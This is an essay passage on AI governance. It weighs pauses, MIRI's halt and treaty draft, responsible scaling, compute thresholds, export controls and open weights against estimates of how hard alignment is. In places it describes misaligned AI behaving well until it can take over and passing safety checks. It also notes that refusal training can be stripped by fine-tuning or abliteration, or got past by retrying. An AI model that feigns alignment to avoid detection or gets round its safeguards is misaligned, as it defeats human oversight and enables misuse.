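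So the two sides could agree on how likely alignment is to be hard. The commenter's argument is strongest if a failed moratorium leaves the world roughly where it would have been without one, and Martin's is strongest if the failure puts the most reckless developer in the lead. Martin accepted that the other strategies also carry risks. Cooperative Development might be too weak to prevent a catastrophe if attack is much easier than defense, and Strategic Advantage might provoke a world war or produce misaligned AI sooner.

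Uncertainty also makes it valuable to be able to change course. Martin and colleagues point out that governments could tighten Cooperative Development step by step into a moratorium, whereas a country that had started a race would find it hard to win back the trust that a treaty needs. Governments may also be able to move from a moratorium back to Cooperative Development, although better chips could make AI progress suddenly fast once the limits were lifted. Martin and colleagues therefore suggest Cooperative Development as the default while people remain unsure. This works only if signs that alignment is hard appear early enough for governments to act. From about level 6 on Martin's scale, a misaligned system behaves well for as long as that serves its plans, so governments may get the least warning when a moratorium is most needed.

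## Pausing or halting development

MIRI, which began as a technical research institute and has since moved into policy, makes the most direct argument from difficult alignment to a halt. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) sets it out in five numbered points:

1. AI progress will not stop at human level. Systems about as general as people will probably lead quickly to superintelligence, which far surpasses people at everything, including science and war.
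2. A superintelligence will very probably pursue goals persistently, because nobody can complete long tasks in a surprising world without working around obstacles.
3. It will very probably pursue the wrong goals.
4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal. People could get in its way, and it could use the resources they live on.
5. Governments can prevent this with a sufficiently aggressive response.

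The third point includes the claim that alignment is difficult. MIRI argues that engineers design the learning process but not the system it produces, and that they have no way to give a system a particular goal or check that it has one. Its main analogy is evolution. Natural selection "trained" humans only to pass on their genes, but it produced a taste for sugar and fat, which stopped serving that aim once people invented junk food. MIRI also argues that testing does not solve the problem, because a system that cannot take over has every reason to behave well, even if it would take over given the chance.

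The other points matter much less without this one. MIRI accepts that persistence is good in a system with good goals, so if developers could choose the goals reliably, a superintelligence would be very useful. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at more than 90% if governments do not step in soon. If the first four points must all hold, each needs a probability of about 97%, given the ones before it, for their combined probability to reach 90%. For someone who accepts the other three at 97%, the combined probability is 46% if wrong goals have an even chance, which is still a terrible risk, and about 2% if wrong goals have a 2% chance.

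MIRI wants a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, at least until there is a scientific consensus that people can build it without destroying themselves. It thinks reaching that consensus could take several generations of researchers, so a pause of a year or two would achieve little. It also opposes waiting for clearer signs of danger, arguing that nobody can predict which system will be too capable to stop. As a first step, it wants governments to build the ability to shut down advanced AI projects, which it calls an "off switch". They would track the hardware these projects use, confine advanced work to a few monitored sites and agree in advance who can order a shutdown. An off switch would also help with smaller accidents, so people who reject MIRI's view of alignment could support it without supporting the ban.

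MIRI doubts that even a well-funded crash program would solve alignment, because the organizers could not tell sound proposals from fatal ones and many people would have an incentive to oversell their work. Whoever decides when to lift the ban MIRI proposes would face the same problem. A long delay would give the field time to develop better judgment, but MIRI's argument depends on that happening as well as on technical progress.

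### Why a pause might backfire

In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), an essay for an online debate, Nora Belrose made two separate objections to a pause. She thought a global pause was very unlikely, so any pause that did happen would be partial and would do more harm than good. She also opposed an effective global pause, because the world authority needed to enforce it might become a permanent tyranny. She later added a note at the top of the essay because readers kept confusing the two objections.

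Belrose opposes a partial pause partly because alignment researchers need capable models to learn from. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, they had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on and spent their time on theory, much of which she considers useless or misleading. She counts MIRI's analogy with evolution as misleading. Methods such as RLHF became much more useful once researchers had language models to try them on. She expected a pause to bring back a "winter" in which plausible but false ideas survive because nobody can test them.

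This step depends on some optimism about alignment, because experiments on today's models are valuable only if their lessons carry over to much more capable ones, which MIRI doubts. One reader objected that RLHF may teach a model to play a nicer character without changing its goals. The reader added that MIRI's failure to solve alignment is poor evidence that the problem is easy, since that failure is what one would expect if the problem is as hard as MIRI thinks.

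Optimists about alignment can also object to Belrose's argument, because a pause on building more capable models would still let researchers study existing ones, and the models of 2026 offer far more to study than GPT-3 did. The argument is therefore stronger against a pause of decades, when researchers might run out of things to learn from existing models, than against a pause of a few years.

Her claim that a partial pause would move AI work to less careful developers or countries requires less optimism about alignment. It can hold even if alignment is quite hard, as long as careful developers are noticeably more likely to succeed than careless ones. Decker (2026) gives a recent version of this argument in *Three Points About AI Safety*. Decker argues that safety measures such as extra monitoring or a delay at a risky moment take money and time, so companies can use them only if they have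 a lead. If the leading companies paused now, their rivals would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years, which makes it easier to leave a pause for later. The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, although Decker says the views are independent of the sponsorship.

Decker argues against leading companies stopping alone, but people can oppose that and still want everyone to stop. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, opposes stopping alone but thinks a global pause offers the best chance of survival.

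Belrose also expected a temporary pause to make later progress more sudden, because chips and ideas would accumulate while training was restricted and developers would use them all at once when the restrictions ended. This argument doesn't require optimism about alignment, and a sudden jump is more dangerous if alignment is hard. The argument does depend on how the pause is designed. Less would accumulate if the pause also covered chip production and research on algorithms, and governments could lift the limits in stages. One of Belrose's opponents in the debate complained that nobody was proposing to remove every limit at once.

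Belrose's objection that a successful global pause could lead to tyranny is strong only if the risk from AI is low. In the comments, she put the chance of tyranny at roughly 30–40% if the effort to stop AI worked, and the risk of catastrophe from a technical failure of alignment at 1–2%. On those estimates, if tyranny is as bad as extinction, such a pause would do more harm than good. But someone who agrees with her about tyranny could still want the pause if they think the risk from AI is much higher. If a pause has a 35% chance of leading to tyranny but reduces the risk from AI from 95% to 50%, as in the hard case of the pause calculation, the chance of avoiding both disasters is 0.65 × 0.50, or about 33%, compared with 5% if companies build now.

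The argument over feasibility was less conclusive. Belrose's opponent in the comments described a pause as a stop-gap on the way to international regulation, starting with steps governments could take at once, such as monitoring computing power and making clear that existing laws apply to AI. Belrose answered that calling a pause a stop-gap does not make the later agreement happen. The opponent replied that few treaties have backfired even when they fell short, citing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which mostly contained nuclear weapons without creating a world dictatorship.

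Another participant claimed that no government had effectively banned a powerful and profitable technology in the past 150 years. The replies mentioned human cloning and CFCs, the refrigerant gases that damaged the ozone layer. These are imperfect comparisons, since neither gave countries much military advantage and industry found substitutes for CFCs. But *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint* finds a surprisingly varied record of delay and restraint, including for technologies then considered strategically promising and nearly inevitable. It adds that people probably underestimate how often this has happened, because technologies that nobody deployed are hard to study. This record justifies only slightly more optimism about restraining AI, and it does not show that restraint would be wise.

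### Two positions in between

Holden Karnofsky's *We're Not Ready* (2023) shows that a person's ideal policy can be far from the one they consider practical. He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI, or something similarly bad, between 10% and 90% if developers built sufficiently advanced systems soon, and he thought even decades might not be enough time to prepare. If everyone shared his views, he wrote, the world would stop improving general AI systems, building more of the chips most useful for large training runs, and developing algorithms that could make general systems significantly more capable. Work would resume only when people knew how to go a little further at negligible risk, and would stop again before the next dangerous step. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

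This is close to what MIRI wants, but Karnofsky was unsure whether to campaign for it, because a campaign might produce something much worse. He thought a law against training runs larger than those at the time would probably be good, even if no other country had joined yet, if the public broadly supported it and it was meant to last until scientists could show that the risks were limited. He thought a pause by executive order, with patchy enforcement and a good chance that the next president would cancel it, would be bad. His estimate of difficulty explains why he wanted a pause in principle, but his view of a particular pause depended on who would enforce it and for how long.

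As a compromise, Karnofsky supported responsible scaling policies, in which a company commits in advance to stop if its models become dangerous before it has adequate protections. People who think alignment is hard can accept such a rule because they expect it to force a stop, and it is also acceptable to people who think alignment is easy and don't expect it to be triggered. This helps build a coalition, but it postpones the disagreement until someone has to decide whether the protections are adequate.

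Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, wants governments to "build the brakes" now and decide later how much to use them. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* names three things that make AI development safer: safety progress (the ability to develop more capable systems safely), risk evaluation (the ability to measure and forecast the danger), and capability restraint (the ability to slow or steer development when safety requires it). Each can partly make up for the others. For example, less restraint is necessary if safety research is fast, and good risk evaluation shows when restraint is needed.

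His main reason for restraint is that safety research takes time, even if AI systems do most of it. He argues that anyone who admits people might need a slowdown to survive, but still rules one out, has in effect decided that in this case "our plan is to die". He also offers a rough test of how long to wait. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence would end both dangers, another year of delay is worthwhile by his estimate if it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage points, depending on the weight given to future generations. He thinks further research could easily reduce the risk by that much each year for at least a few years.

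Whether a pause is worth continuing depends on how quickly it reduces the risk, but the total risk limits how long that reduction can last. If someone puts the total at 1%, a pause cannot remove more than one percentage point. If each year of delay does as much harm as 0.75 points of risk, the pause is worthwhile for at most about 16 months. If the harm is equivalent to 0.1 points a year, the limit is ten years. Carlsmith criticizes advocates who treat a 1% risk as enough to justify restraint without asking how fast research is reducing it.

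His reasons for caution are mostly practical. Research on algorithms is much harder for governments to monitor than large collections of chips, and better algorithms make any hidden chips more dangerous each year. An international body that approves new systems might need to see technical secrets. Restraint could also concentrate power in whoever controls the approved projects, let authoritarian countries catch up, or cause a political backlash without making anyone safer.

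Carlsmith and MIRI also disagree about what should happen during a pause. Carlsmith wants researchers to study real AI systems and use them to speed up alignment research. He expects a pause to be hard to sustain for decades, so he wants rules for approving the next step as well as for stopping. People who are pessimistic enough about present methods have less use for such rules. They may want to stop all AI development first and decide what to do next later, or to use the pause to make people more intelligent.

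### Whether rivals could agree to stop

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that competition over AI may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other will do the same. People often describe it instead as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In Carlsmith's stag hunt example with two countries, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the other does, and 10% if neither rushes.

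To see how alignment difficulty affects this game, suppose that a country values survival at 1 in a world it leads, 0.75 in a world neither country leads, and 0.5 in a world its rival leads, and that the two countries are equally likely to win a race. The rows for hard alignment use Carlsmith's risks, and the rows for easy alignment use a risk of 2% if either country rushes and 1% if neither does.

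| Alignment | The country's choice | Value if the rival holds back | Value if the rival rushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Hold back | 0.675 | 0.20 |
| Hard | Rush | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Easy | Hold back | 0.743 | 0.49 |
| Easy | Rush | 0.98 | 0.735 |

If alignment is hard, a country does better to hold back if its rival does, so an agreement could last as long as each side trusts the other to keep it. If alignment is easy, a country does better to rush whatever its rival does. Both countries would still do slightly better if both held back (0.743) than if both rushed (0.735), but each would be tempted to cheat. The values are invented, but they show how estimates of alignment's difficulty and of a treaty's feasibility may be correlated without any bias, since a person who thinks alignment is easy has good reason to expect a treaty to fail.

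However, governments' willingness to agree to a pause depends on how hard they believe alignment is, rather than on how hard it actually is. Carlsmith notes that a country that does not take the risk seriously will rush regardless of what its rival does, and may not want an agreement. If alignment is hard, convincing governments of this is part of making a treaty feasible.

The time that alignment needs also determines whether a treaty is necessary. On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei published a post rejecting a pause as infeasible and undesirable. *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes his reasons: authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes that people can build it safely. He added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is an unusually clear commitment to let a belief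 about alignment decide a policy, although it does not specify what evidence would change Anthropic's view.

Lifland, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, infers that Amodei expects a slowdown within the United States to make the risk very small. Lifland's group thinks that reducing the risk that far would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, so it wants an immediate pause followed by a serious attempt to negotiate with China. It would support resuming development only if China seemed determined to race anyway, and then as slowly as possible without losing. MIRI would reject this fallback because it thinks that everyone dies whoever wins. Lifland's group must think that a careful winner has some chance of avoiding that outcome.

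### Whether a pause would end

People who accept a temporary pause may still oppose one that could become permanent. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds the fear of a permanent pause strange, because people will not forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters think. She compares the fear to that of a person on fire who does not want the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. She also thinks it underestimates future people, who could decide for themselves when to restart development.

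wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, gives an economic reason to worry. On this account, AI advances because chips steadily improve and because investors keep spending more. The spending depends on momentum, so a pause would probably scare off investors and bring on an AI winter, leaving only the slow improvement in chips. The author considers a future without superintelligence worse than a moderate existential risk, and turns the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book around: "if no one builds it, everyone dies".

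This argument supports a long delay better than a permanent one. Suppose that a training run costs $10 billion today and that the price of computing halves every two years. After 20 years, the same run would cost about $10 million, which thousands of organizations could afford even if investors had lost interest. For the delay to be permanent, something would have to keep preventing people from building superintelligence.

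A law could do that if it demanded proof of safety. Another contributor to the 2023 debate doubted that developers could meet such a standard within decades, or perhaps even centuries. A pause of this kind would last longest if alignment is hard to verify, whether or not it is hard to achieve. Grace answers that future people could relax the standard. But by then they might have grown used to living without the technology, and the officials who enforce the ban would have reasons to keep it. The more often societies have held back promising technologies for a long time, the more plausible both a pause and a permanent ban become.

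Very pessimistic people also care less whether a pause becomes permanent, since they would prefer almost any future without superintelligence to the risk of building it. wolajacy addresses the argument to people who think the risk is moderate, many of whom might accept a five-year pause if they trusted it to end.

### Proposals to stop until a condition is met

Some proposals set conditions for further development rather than a fixed length of time. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute released in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), who writes about AI, reads it as roughly a demand that nobody take a step with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence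 under anything like present conditions.

A person can sign this without thinking alignment is very hard, as long as they think developers should have to convince other scientists before they proceed. But the consensus condition makes the length of the ban depend on how much experts disagree, as well as on how hard the problem is. There can be no broad consensus as long as serious researchers put the risk anywhere from about 1% to more than 90%, even if the optimists are right. An optimist who signs therefore gives the pessimists something close to a veto. Carlsmith warns against standards this demanding, because other dangers continue during the wait. The condition about the public does not depend on difficulty, since people might reasonably refuse a superintelligence that every expert considered safe.

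In the autumn of 2026, people at the AI companies also began to discuss limits on AI models. *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* (Newton, 2026) describes an emerging push to cap how smart models may become. This was a major topic in early October at The Curve, an annual conference in Berkeley for AI executives, officials and nonprofits, where the discussions felt more urgent than in earlier years, partly because of the Hugging Face hack. In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits for the whole industry (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

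Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, followed on November 30. They want the leading companies to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and to require safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as safety and alignment methods improve and people become more capable. Altman and Brockman write that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control over the future (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

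Their reasoning does not require alignment to be hard, because they argue that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) goes further. He thinks the basic danger is the power that superintelligence would give people, including easier ways to make dangerous technologies, and that much alignment work increases this danger by speeding up progress. On his view, good news about alignment could be a reason for more restraint.

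However, raising the limits in steps rests on an assumption about difficulty, that each level is a fair guide to the next and safeguards that work at one level will give some warning before they fail. This is reasonable if problems grow gradually. But if a system behaves well until it is strong enough to take over, as MIRI expects, companies could pass every check up to the last one.

The limits would also need a metric, and Pachocki suggested basing them partly on perplexity. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) explains that perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of 8 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between eight equally likely continuations. Better models have lower perplexity, so a cap on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

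Perplexity is an incomplete measure of capability, though, because reinforcement learning can make a model better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text. Companies that had reached the limit could therefore keep improving their models with more reinforcement learning. If Hubinger is right that reinforcement learning on long tasks is the most likely source of dangerous misalignment, the limit could slow AI progress while shifting more of it to the riskiest form of training.

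## Controls on computing power

A limit on computing power applies before a model is trained, unlike a limit on perplexity, which applies to the finished model. Besides skilled staff, a company needs data, algorithms and chips to build a leading AI system. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that chips are the easiest of these for governments to control.

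Anyone who obtains data, an algorithm or a finished model can copy it at almost no cost, but a chip is a physical object, and whoever holds it can cut off other users. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips in data centers that draw a great deal of power, which makes such large collections hard to hide. Governments can count the chips and measure their speed. Very few companies make them. When the paper appeared, Nvidia designed over 90% of the graphics chips in data centers, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured most of the world's advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML alone made the most advanced lithography machines that TSMC relied on.

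Controls on these chips need not affect ordinary computing. Sastry and colleagues estimate that fewer than 1 in 400,000 chips produced in 2022 were AI chips for data centers. They add that governments might control training, instead of waiting to regulate how people use a model, because a single copy runs on so few chips that regulators would struggle to find every copy, especially stolen ones. But they warn that compute controls could also entrench authoritarian governments, and they disagree among themselves about which controls would be desirable.

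### How a training threshold works

A training threshold is a number of arithmetic operations above which a rule applies. Regulators can estimate how many operations a planned training run will take by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform almost 10¹⁵ operations a second, and Sastry and colleagues assume that developers get about 30% of that in practice. At this rate, 30,000 H100s would take about 130 days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

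In 2023, a US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. For models trained on biological sequences, the threshold was only 10²³, because even a small model of this kind might help someone design a weapon. President Trump has since revoked the order. Governments can also use such thresholds to trigger inspections, license requirements or bans.

Other rules limit how much computing power one owner or customer can assemble. The less they have, the longer a forbidden training run would take, so regulators can use these limits to enforce a training threshold.

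### Stopping everyone

For someone who thinks alignment is very hard, controls have to stop every developer, including the most careful. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI drafted a treaty for this purpose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The United States and China would lead it, and each would have a veto. The authors estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years if the two countries paused without enforcing the limits elsewhere.

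The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and developers may use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs need no permission. The draft also caps further training of existing models at 10²³ operations, to stop developers from greatly improving them.

These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the treaty would forbid training it again. The authors would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict this before training. They also want to leave some room for algorithms to improve.

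Within 120 days, countries would have to move any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Running efficiently, they would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with an undeclared cluster just under the limit could therefore run small experiments but would find a banned training run impractical.

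In the declared facilities, inspectors would check that companies were running permitted models and not training forbidden ones. They could install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. They could also slow the connections between chips, because training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, the chips would have to stay off. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data center.

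Finding existing chips would be harder. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate data centers with about 10,000 H100s but expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. They admit that enforcing a limit of 16 would be challenging.

The draft also restricts research, since better algorithms would let developers build more capable models without exceeding the limits. The restrictions would cover more efficient ways to train general-purpose AI, methods for spreading training across many small sites, and better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Governments would interview researchers, monitor where they work, place auditors in high-risk organizations and encourage whistleblowers. The authors estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only hundreds are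 critical to progress. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogs 28 ways to check whether countries are obeying limits on research.

These measures are much more intrusive than counting chips, and Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They accept it partly because they think alignment could take decades. Algorithms would improve less during a shorter halt, which would leave the limits on computing power more effective, so someone who expected alignment to take two more years would have less reason to restrict research.

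### Keeping a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2023 that researchers were not on track to align superhuman AI, but that the problem was solvable. He expected methods that depend on human ratings, such as RLHF, to fail for superhuman systems, and he thought only about 300 people were working on alignment, compared with perhaps 100,000 on AI as a whole. But he considered alignment an ordinary machine-learning problem that researchers could increasingly study through experiments. He called for an effort like Operation Warp Speed, the US program that sped up the development of Covid vaccines.

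In 2024, Aschenbrenner argued that the US government should lead a national project to build superintelligence. He thought a secure lead over China would let the United States slow down at the most dangerous stage and put more work into alignment. This plan makes most sense if alignment is moderately hard. An 18-month lead would allow an extra year of alignment work, but not an extra 20 years. If alignment needs no extra time, the lead is useful only for other purposes, such as defense or trade.

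Export controls could lengthen such a lead by limiting the chips available to a rival. The United States has expanded its controls on advanced chips and chip-making equipment since October 2022. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains the latest rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026. It addresses a gap that let Chinese companies rent restricted chips in other countries. Suppliers now need a license if they know their chips will go to a data center providing significant computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to about 758 H100s. The rule also requires licenses for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a greater risk that buyers will divert chips, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce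 moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

The lead that such controls provide depends on how quickly algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls to about a third each year. At that rate, a rival with the same algorithms but a third of the leading country's computing power could train an equally capable model about a year later, and one with a tenth could do so about two years later. These figures apply only if the rival cannot get more chips, so the delays would shrink as its own chip industry grew.

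Even a long lead helps with alignment only if the leader uses the time to work on alignment, and export controls do nothing to stop American companies from racing one another. The controls also serve commercial aims that can conflict with keeping a lead. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control agency, made it easier to sell Nvidia's H200, a more advanced chip than the H100, to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of refusal for such sales with case-by-case review. By November, Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China despite having US approval, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

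Using controls to keep a lead could also make a worldwide halt harder to enforce later. Sastry and colleagues warn that denying chips to China gives it more reason to build a supply chain without American involvement. MIRI's draft treaty relies on inspectors monitoring a small number of chip factories, so a separate Chinese supply chain would make the treaty more dependent on China's cooperation.

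### Misuse and rivalry

Someone who thinks alignment is easy may still want strict export controls. A hostile government could use an aligned system for surveillance, cyberattacks or war, and the system would be more useful to that government because it followed instructions. The announcement of the November rule, BIS (2026), justifies the rule on national security grounds and does not mention the danger of people losing control of AI. The announcement also promotes the worldwide use of American technology for legitimate commerce.

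Another reason for controls is to prevent misuse by criminals and terrorists. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and restricted exports of some model weights. *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI* describes the rule's purpose as keeping advanced AI away from malicious actors. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally removed most of it in November 2026.

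Limits on chips are a fairly weak defense against this kind of misuse. Sastry and colleagues note that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train. They also describe how researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 with one chip and $200. This was possible because Meta had published the weights, and controls on large clusters cannot prevent such changes. Someone who is mainly worried about misuse might therefore want a low computing threshold for biological models and a much higher one for models in general.

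### What a preferred threshold reveals

MIRI, Aschenbrenner and a politician who fears China but thinks alignment is trivial could all support controls on computing power. Support for controls in general is therefore weak evidence of how difficult someone thinks alignment is, and the details of the controls they support are more informative.

| Rule | Whom it limits | Threshold | What happens above it |
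|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | Developers everywhere | 10²⁴ operations in a training run | A ban |
| US rule of November 2026 | Data centers serving companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries | Computing power equal to about 758 H100s | Suppliers need a license |
| US executive order of 2023 | Developers in the United States | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for biological models | Developers must report |

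A data center just below the threshold in the November rule could offer these customers about 47 times the computing power MIRI would allow in an undeclared cluster. A company that rented all of it could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 15 days. This would defeat MIRI's purpose, but it might not matter much to someone who only wants Chinese companies to remain behind American ones.

It would also help to ask supporters whether they would accept the same limits on their own country's companies. Someone who values controls mainly for competition would reject MIRI's draft, because it would give up the American lead and give China a veto. It would help even more to ask what would persuade supporters to lift the controls. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions such as a record of solving alignment problems over several years and a consensus that the methods work. Someone mainly concerned about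 rivalry might instead lift the controls after a change of government in China, even if nobody had learned anything about alignment.

Even these answers would not show for certain what a person believes about alignment. Scher and colleagues argue that a 10% chance of extinction is enough to justify their treaty, and that people might support a halt because of misuse, unemployment or concentration of power. A pessimist about alignment might reject the treaty because they distrust the governments that would enforce it. Preferring a very low worldwide threshold is evidence that someone thinks alignment is hard only if their reasons include alignment.

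### Whether better algorithms defeat the controls

The main objection to limits on computing power is that better algorithms let small computers do what once required large ones. In an online debate in 2024, one critic of a moratorium predicted that stopping large training runs would gain a year or two at most. The critic expected researchers to turn to small experiments on efficiency that would let people build dangerous AI on personal computers.

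If the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, regulators would have to reduce their limit on undeclared clusters at the same rate to keep preventing that capability. A limit of 16 H100s would fall below a single H100 after three years. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, which equals nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.

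A limit on computing power that weakens every year as algorithms improve can still delay dangerous AI for a long time. Suppose a dangerous system would take 10²⁷ operations to train with today's algorithms. An undeclared cluster of 16 H100s can perform about 5 × 10²³ operations a year, so algorithms would have to become 2,000 times more efficient before it could train the system in one year.

| Improvement in algorithms each year | Time until the cluster could train the system in a year |
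|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | about 19 years |
| 3-fold | about 7 years |
| 10-fold | about 3 years |

The figure of 10²⁷ is invented, and nobody knows how large a training run would have to be to produce a dangerous system. The table also shows why MIRI wants to restrict research. If restrictions slowed the improvement from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, the limits would last about 12 years longer. If AI systems sped up research instead, the limits might last only a few years.

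Sastry and colleagues reply differently, arguing that developers with many chips benefit from better algorithms too. As long as larger training runs produce better models, the most capable ones will still come from a few developers that governments can regulate. This is a good answer for someone who wants to keep a lead over rivals, because a lead depends on relative capability. It is less reassuring to someone who thinks any misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. On that view, a model becomes dangerous at some fixed level of capability, even if a larger company has a better one.

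Smuggling raises a similar issue. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, that is around a million chips. If they were as fast as H100s and worked together efficiently, 1% of them could perform 10²⁴ operations in little more than a day. Controls that let this many chips through may still slow a rival down, but they could not enforce MIRI's limits.

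However, China did not agree to the US export controls and has little reason to help enforce them. Under MIRI's treaty, it would have to declare its chips and let other countries inspect them. The smuggling shows that many chips may be hard to trace, but not how many would stay hidden if both governments wanted to find them. A government that joined the treaty in bad faith would be a more serious problem, because it could hide chips while appearing to cooperate.

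A defender of controls in the 2024 debate compared chips to pseudoephedrine, a cold medicine that governments restrict because people can turn it into methamphetamine. Some gets through, but the restrictions still make methamphetamine harder to produce. The critic answered that imperfect controls are not good enough if a single failure could kill most of humanity, as an engineered pathogen might. Both arguments have some merit because they concern different dangers. A few smuggled chips could be enough to misuse an existing model, but training a superintelligence will probably still require a very large cluster for years to come.

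Those years become harder to secure the longer governments wait. MIRI's draft focuses on training because its authors judged that the models of August 2025 could not do enough AI research by themselves to bring superintelligence much closer. Once models can do that, a developer could make progress on algorithms by running the models it already has. Inspectors would then have to monitor what models were working on, which the authors expect to be much harder than detecting training.

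## Open release of model weights

Limits on large training runs do not restrict models that developers have already published. Whether developers should publish model weights is only loosely connected to how hard alignment is, and someone who believes alignment is easy may support or oppose publishing them.

### What a developer gives up

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can monitor its use, ban users, repair defeated safeguards and, if necessary, withdraw the model. Publishing the weights permanently removes these options, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis from the UK AI Security Institute. People can then run copies on unmonitored private systems and remove the safeguards. Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests, but a little more training can undo this. Another method, abliteration,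 finds and suppresses the internal activity that produces refusals.

Even without such changes, recent open models often help with attacks. In *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested a leading Chinese open model. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but it never refused in ten tasks that involved building an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past the refusal by trying a few more times.

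Publishing the weights also makes mistakes harder to correct. If researchers find a hidden fault after release, the developer of a closed model can fix it for every user at once, while the developer of an open model can only publish a corrected version, which people may not switch to.

### Opposite conclusions from easy alignment

If alignment is easy and present methods are enough, one could conclude that wide access is safe. On this view, the systems will not turn against people by themselves, so the greater danger is that only a few companies or governments will control them. Publishing the weights makes this less likely, because people outside those groups can use similarly capable systems to compete and defend themselves.

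The belief that alignment is easy can also support an argument against open release. A system that is easy to align will obey anyone, including someone who wants to attack a hospital's computers. Martin concluded in *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* that more resources should go to addressing misuse and geopolitics in easy scenarios, since misuse is then a larger share of the total risk.

If alignment is easy, developers can prevent misuse by aligning their models to refuse harmful requests, but only while they control the weights. Anyone who downloads an open model can train it with the same methods, and easy alignment would also make it easy to align the model with a new purpose. In one case, researchers removed Llama 2's safety training for $200.

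However, Martin's argument is about shares of the total risk, which are not enough to decide whether to publish weights. If misuse carries a 5% risk of catastrophe and misalignment adds 1%, misuse accounts for five-sixths of the total. If misalignment instead adds 45%, misuse accounts for a tenth. The risk from misuse is 5% in both cases, so keeping weights private prevents no more misuse when alignment is easy than when it is hard.

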